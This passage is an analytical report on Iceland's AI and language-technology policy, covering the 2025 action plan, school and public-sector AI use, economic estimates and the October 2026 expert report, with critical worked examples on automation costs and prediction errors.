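The government has moved more slowly on a joint policy. The steering group wanted a ten-year policy by the end of 2024, preferably approved by Alþingi, but the question was still undecided in July 2025. In practice, however, the two subjects have grown closer, moving from separate ministries in 2024 to a single ministry a year later. The expert report of October 2026 also covers both, as Iceland Review noted.

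The ministry wrote in 2025 that preparations for revising the current language plan had to begin that year. The plan is about to expire, which again raises the committee's question of what should come next. Foreign models are now much better at Icelandic.

### What the state should still pay for

Foreign models have weakened the case for building general tools from scratch. For example, the consortium planned to build and compare three translation systems, but general-purpose models can now translate too. A small state cannot expect to keep up with such models on 100 million krónur a year.

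When the programme began, Google Translate already handled Icelandic and was popular in Iceland. Nikulásdóttir and colleagues still wanted an Icelandic system because Google published neither its code nor its training data and had not designed its system for specialised fields. These arguments still partly hold. A hospital may not want to send recordings of patients to a company abroad, and a foreign supplier can raise its prices or neglect a language that brings in little money.

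The first programme's data have stayed useful longer than its software. Collecting data was a large part of the programme, according to a presentation published by Language Data Space (2026), a European platform for sharing language data. The programme's text collections proved useful for training chatbots, although its planners did not have chatbots in mind.

More data will still be useful. *Mikilvægi málgagna fyrir þróun máltæknilausna* (Nikulásdóttir, 2025) distinguished between the huge quantities of text needed to train a basic model, specialised text for adapting it to a task, and carefully checked examples for testing it. Nikulásdóttir's language technology company, Grammatek, stands to gain from public investment, but the distinction is sound. Almannarómur has continued to collect text, and in November 2025 Reykjavík City joined its campaign for contributions from businesses and institutions.

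The purpose of the programme was to make Icelandic available in the products people use, and charging for the data could easily have led companies to leave it out. The objection that open data are a gift from Icelandic taxpayers to some of the world's richest companies is partly true, and an open licence does not oblige a company to keep supporting Icelandic. But open data also help smaller competitors. Miðeind's *Tveggja ára og talar betri íslensku en flest* (2026), a sponsored article, put the number of Icelanders who had used the company's proofreading, translation and transcription website at over 40,000, about a tenth of the population. If that is right, there is still demand for specialised Icelandic tools alongside ChatGPT.

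Arnþórsson (2026), in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, argued that public data are a national resource and that the state must create its own language model. This would give Iceland more control over how the model handles sensitive information and Icelandic prejudices. But training one from scratch would be a poor use of money. Leading models learn from trillions of words, so the four billion words that OpenAI received would be at most a thousandth of the usual amount.

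Training a freely available model further on Icelandic would be much cheaper. Iceland can also share the cost with speakers of related languages. The University of Iceland and Miðeind joined an EU-funded project in 2023 to build a large model for the Germanic languages, including Icelandic. Either way, the state would still need to pay for Icelandic text and independent tests, which foreign companies have little reason to produce for such a small market.

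## Education, business and public services

Software that works in Icelandic helps little unless people can judge its output and employers find good uses for it. The committee addressed these needs under its education and business pillars, and it also examined public bodies' progress with digital technology.

### Schools and teachers

The committee wanted schools to teach children from an early age to think critically and to find and judge information. It also proposed using AI to relieve teachers of marking and administration, and said Iceland should train more technical specialists.

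The case for information literacy has grown stronger since 2021, because chatbots now write fluent but sometimes false text on any subject. But pupils who struggle to read a text can hardly judge whether it is reliable. In the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, 47% of Icelandic boys and 32% of girls lacked basic reading comprehension, according to a 2024 study of AI's economic prospects by Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið. The boys' share had doubled since 2009. Ordinary reading lessons may therefore do more for information literacy than lessons about AI.

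The proposal to automate marking has held up less well. Teachers learn what a class has misunderstood by marking its essays, and they lose some of that knowledge if a computer does the work. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, pupils can also have AI write their essays, and automatic marking then measures very little of what they have learned. Using AI to help with timetables, lesson plans and letters to parents is safer. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction by classifying systems that assess what pupils have learned as high-risk.

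The 2025 action plan has two actions for schools, both due in spring 2027. In action 12, the education ministry and its agency for school services are to study the needs of pupils, teachers and parents, work out the costs, and try AI tools in a few schools. Action 13 covers rules and guidance on matters such as personal data, discrimination and copyright. According to Menningar-, nýsköpunar- og háskólaráðuneytið, these standards will also inform school inspections and a description of the skills teachers need. This could give them more influence than published advice alone, but they are due more than four years after pupils started using chatbots in 2022.

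A larger trial began sooner. In November 2025, the education ministry and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a national pilot to give hundreds of teachers access to Claude for work such as preparing lessons. This is close to what the committee had in mind, since teachers, rather than pupils, use it. The pilot's results so far are unclear. Teachers' reports of time saved would be weak evidence of success, because people often misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken. A comparison with similar teachers who had no access would be more convincing, especially if it also covered what both groups' pupils learned.

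Under Action 14, which is for adults, the culture ministry was to analyse what training different groups need and open a website listing courses and events, both by spring 2026. The website resembles a small part of the "AI forum" that the government dropped from the draft plan. The ministry particularly wanted to reach older people, jobseekers and residents of sparsely populated areas. It did not list women, which is surprising because the 2024 study put 62% of working women and 49% of working men in jobs that AI is likely to affect greatly, and cited surveys in which women were less likely than men to use AI.

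None of the three education actions is mainly about training specialists. The 2024 study cited Finland as an example, where ten universities share a programme for 100 new doctoral students in AI, with €25.5 million in state funding. Scaled to Iceland's population, the programme would train about seven people, too few to sustain courses in every branch of the field. Iceland will therefore probably have to keep sending students abroad and recruiting foreign experts, which the study also recommended.

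### Carrying research into business

For businesses, the committee proposed better digital skills, a clearer path from research to practical use, and incentives such as a wider tax deduction.

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) had pressed hardest for moving research into use. Its *How Iceland Can Benefit from AI*, from March 2021, argues that new AI technology mostly starts in universities and reaches industry only if someone transfers it. Other countries pay applied research institutes to do this, and IIIM named FCAI in Finland, the Alexandra Institute in Denmark and DFKI in Germany. It called such an institute an "innovation conveyor belt". It argued that Iceland could not be sure of adopting each new generation of AI without at least one, and that the lack of state support was the biggest single threat to the country's part in the fourth industrial revolution.

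DFKI is IIIM's best evidence. It opened in 1988 with a handful of employees and grew to over 1,000 researchers in five cities. It had also produced more than 80 start-ups, most of them still in business. But Germany has about 200 times as many people as Iceland, so an Icelandic institute of the same size relative to population would have about five researchers. IIIM also chose a successful institute as its example, and a fair test would include institutes that achieved little. IIIM stood to benefit too, since it already did this kind of work and would have been an obvious candidate for the money.

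IIIM's argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because Icelandic businesses can now subscribe to foreign chatbots without help from local researchers. It still holds where the problem or the data are local. For example, under action 11 of the 2025 plan, the industry ministry is to work with fishing companies to collect data about marine resources, partly through image analysis. Foreign suppliers are unlikely to develop this for Iceland unless asked.

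The committee took the gap seriously but did not accept IIIM's remedy. It cited Danish and Finnish models and left the choice to the government, which eventually chose the joint centre for AI and language technology. Under action 7, Iceland was also to help found a Nordic and Baltic AI centre in Sweden, due to open in autumn 2025. Sharing a centre with larger neighbours is sensible for a country as small as Iceland, though one in Sweden will have little expertise in Icelandic fish processing.

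The tax incentive fared worse, as none of the six business actions in the 2025 plan changes a tax. The actions cover centres, computing power, data and fisheries. The omission may not matter much, because the incentive fits badly with another of the committee's concerns.

### So-so automation

The committee warned against "so-so automation", which it claimed brings no gain in productivity. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but hardly better than them at the work. Self-service checkouts are a common example.

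That claim is wrong as it stands, because producing the same output with less labour is a productivity gain. Suppose a company employs ten people to handle customer enquiries, at a cost of 10 million krónur each per year, and replaces six of them with a system that does the job equally well for 55 million a year. The same output now takes four workers, so output per worker is two and a half times as high. The total cost falls from 100 million krónur to 95 million, so output per króna spent also rises, by about 5%.

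The committee could have said that the gain is small compared with the disruption. The company in the example saves 5 million krónur a year, while six people lose 60 million in wages. Whether the country is better off depends mainly on what those six do next. If they find similar work elsewhere, Iceland gains their new output and keeps the old. If they stay unemployed, the state pays benefits and loses tax revenue, which could easily exceed the company's saving.

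A badly designed tax deduction could make this worse. If the system cost 65 million krónur, buying it would raise the company's total costs from 100 million to 105 million, so the company would keep its staff. But if the state covered a fifth of the price, the company would pay 52 million, its total would fall to 92 million, and it would replace the six people. The country would then spend 105 million krónur on something that used to cost 100 million. An incentive limited to new products, research or staff training would largely avoid this problem, and would be much easier to defend than one that covers any purchase of AI.

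### The government's economic estimates

In 2024, the government ministry Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið estimated that Iceland's economic output could be 500 billion krónur a year higher by 2038 if companies used AI to support their staff rather than replace them. That is about 12.5% of output at the time of the estimate.

The figure comes from Accenture, a consulting firm that had modelled three ways of adopting AI in the world's 22 largest economies. The people-centred approach added the most, 10.3 trillion dollars. The ministry multiplied this by the ratio of Iceland's output to the 22 countries' combined output, about 0.035%. The calculation therefore assumes that an economy built largely on fish, tourism and aluminium gains from AI at the same rate as the United States or Germany. Accenture is also not a neutral forecaster, because it sells advice on adopting AI.

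Iceland Monitor described the 500 billion krónur as how much more would be gained by supporting workers than by replacing them, but the ministry described it as the whole gain from supporting workers. On the ministry's description, the advantage over replacement is smaller, provided that replacement brings any gain. The ministry did not convert Accenture's other two results into krónur, so it gave no Icelandic figure for the difference.

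A separate estimate, based on data from Statistics Iceland, is that AI would add between 0.8% and 6% to output each year from 2025 to 2029, leaving annual output 174 billion to 1,450 billion krónur higher at the end of the period. The headline figure of 500 billion krónur, a gain of 12.5% by 2038, works out at a little over 0.8% a year, near the low end of the annual percentage range.

The upper estimate of 6% is hard to believe even on the method's own assumptions. Jobs that AI affects most could become 4% more productive each year if adoption and training went as well as possible, and all other jobs would gain less. Better AI would add another 2 percentage points. The whole economy could reach 6% only if every job were among the most affected, but the study put almost a quarter of workers in jobs that AI would hardly affect, such as fishing and cleaning. The ministry acknowledged that its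 categories were not based on measurements and that the data on how AI affects each job came from the United States.

The second estimate also does not settle whether AI will replace workers, because it is based on how AI can help people in their existing jobs. For its other evidence, the ministry contrasted Amazon, which it said used technology to make staff more capable, with Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had mainly used AI to cut jobs. In June 2025, however, Amazon's chief executive said AI would probably shrink its office workforce.

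The preference for supporting workers is reasonable as a default, since it spares people a costly change of job, but it makes less sense where there are already too few workers. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast in 2021 that Landspítali, the national hospital, would need about 36% more labour by 2040 without major reforms, and that digital technology could cut staff numbers by about 11%. If the cut applies to the higher figure, the hospital would still need about a fifth more people than before, so software that replaced some of their work would put few of them out of a job.

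### AI and data in public bodies

In a 2020 survey cited by the committee, 13% of state bodies used AI and 64% saw uses for it. The gap is not very surprising, because seeing a use is easy, while adopting AI takes data, money and staff who understand the system. The figures are too old to describe public bodies today. The first action in the 2025 plan included getting better data on how workplaces and the administration use AI, which suggests that ministers did not have good figures then.

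The committee also cited an estimate that digital services would save 9.6 billion krónur a year, or roughly 26,000 krónur per resident. This was an argument for online services in general, many of which involve no AI. Such savings are also realised only if an office spends less or uses the freed time for something else. The same caution applies to a later OECD figure, quoted in the 2024 study, that public employees spend up to 30% of their time on tasks a computer could do. For Iceland's roughly 65,000 public employees, that would equal up to 19,500 full-time jobs, but the tasks are spread across many people's working days, so few whole jobs would disappear.

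Iceland ranked low for open data, meaning public data that anyone may reuse, even though the committee described public databases going back many decades. This is probably because each public body keeps its data in its own way and has little reason to share it. The national data policy promised for spring 2026 was meant to help, partly by bringing in EU rules on sharing data and on particularly valuable public datasets.

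The committee also wanted the state to set an example on security. That was sound advice, because public bodies hold medical, tax and social security records that people cannot refuse to provide. An official who pastes a case file into an unapproved chatbot may be sending it to a company abroad.

The four actions on public services in the 2025 plan all belong to the finance ministry:

| Action | Who carries it out | What they are to deliver | Deadline |
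|---|---|---|---|
| 15. Better state data | Stafrænt Ísland, the state's digital services unit | An overview of state data and standard ways of handling them | Autumn 2026 |
| 16. Guidance for public bodies | Finance ministry | Updated guidelines, including advice on buying AI | Spring 2027 |
| 17. AI in the ministries | Umbra, the ministries' shared service centre | A policy, training and an evaluation of the first trials | Autumn 2026 |
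| 18. AI in public grant funds | Finance ministry | A working system for applications, processing and awards | Autumn 2027 |

Menningar-, nýsköpunar- og háskólaráðuneytið listed security among the priorities for the guidelines, although none of the four is mainly about it. The guidelines build on earlier work with Norway's digitalisation agency. The advice on buying AI responds to a complaint in the 2024 study that procurement rules often hinder public bodies trying new technology. Two of the deadlines fell in autumn 2026, and it is uncertain whether the finance ministry met them.

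Action 18 is the most ambitious because AI would help award money. Checking that an application is complete is a modest task, and an applicant can easily correct a mistake. But a system trained on past awards to rank applications would tend to favour projects like those that won before, which is a poor way to find new ideas. The ministry said AI could make decisions more efficient and shorten the wait for an answer, but did not specify how much of the decision it wanted to leave to the software.

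The tax authority already uses a model to detect undeclared rental income. Staff used to review large numbers of tax returns for it each year. The model now predicts how likely a return is to omit such income before the taxpayer submits it, and the OECD recorded substantial gains in tax collection. This is a good use of AI by the committee's standards because it saves staff time and brings in money that staff would have missed.

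The harm from wrong predictions depends on how the tax authority uses them. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 taxpayers are about to omit rental income from their returns, and a model identifies 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly. These numbers are invented, but wrong flags often outnumber correct ones when the predicted behaviour is rare. Sending all 6,500 people a polite reminder would do little harm, but if the authority sent them automatic tax bills, about three-quarters of the bills would be wrong.

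In autumn 2024, the hospital Landspítali received grants for two projects with Miðeind. One is a search tool that gives quick, clear answers from the hospital's clinical guidelines and other documents. The other turns doctors' dictation into finished text, which a doctor can check before it enters a patient's record. Both tools need to handle Icelandic well, as the committee had expected.

### The expert report of October 2026

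The newest proposals come from the government-appointed expert group that reported in October 2026. Its report, *AI for Good – Iceland as a Model*, makes 69 proposals in ten policy areas, according to All Things Nordic. They cover schools, language technology, data, copyright and public-sector use of AI, as summarised in Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Makes 69 Recommendations* (2026). Most of these subjects were already in the 2021 policy or the 2025 plan. It is unclear how many of the proposals the government accepts.

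Within a week, Olesen (2026) criticised the report in *Er gervigreind til góðs eða bara á blaði?* ("Is AI for good, or just on paper?"). Olesen wrote that the report raises hopes of a purposeful response to AI, but that the quality of the proposals matters less than whether anyone gets the responsibility, money and authority to carry them out.

The AI bill supports Olesen's point. The 2025 plan gave it an owner and a deadline but no budget, and it was late.

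A ministry can be responsible for a goal without having the power to reach it. The education ministry can write guidance on AI, but municipalities run Iceland's compulsory schools and employ their teachers, so the ministry depends on more than 60 local councils to find the time and money for training. There is a similar problem with data within the state. In 2025, the government was preparing a law that would let the finance ministry set technical standards for state computer systems, which suggests that until then the ministry could mostly only ask other bodies to cooperate.

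Sixty-nine proposals are also a lot for a small administration, more than three times the number of actions in the 2025 plan. In the 2024 study, Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið advised Iceland to set clear priorities and spend its limited money in a few areas where it could make a large difference. Ministers who followed that advice would choose perhaps ten of the 69 proposals, fund them properly and openly drop or postpone the rest.
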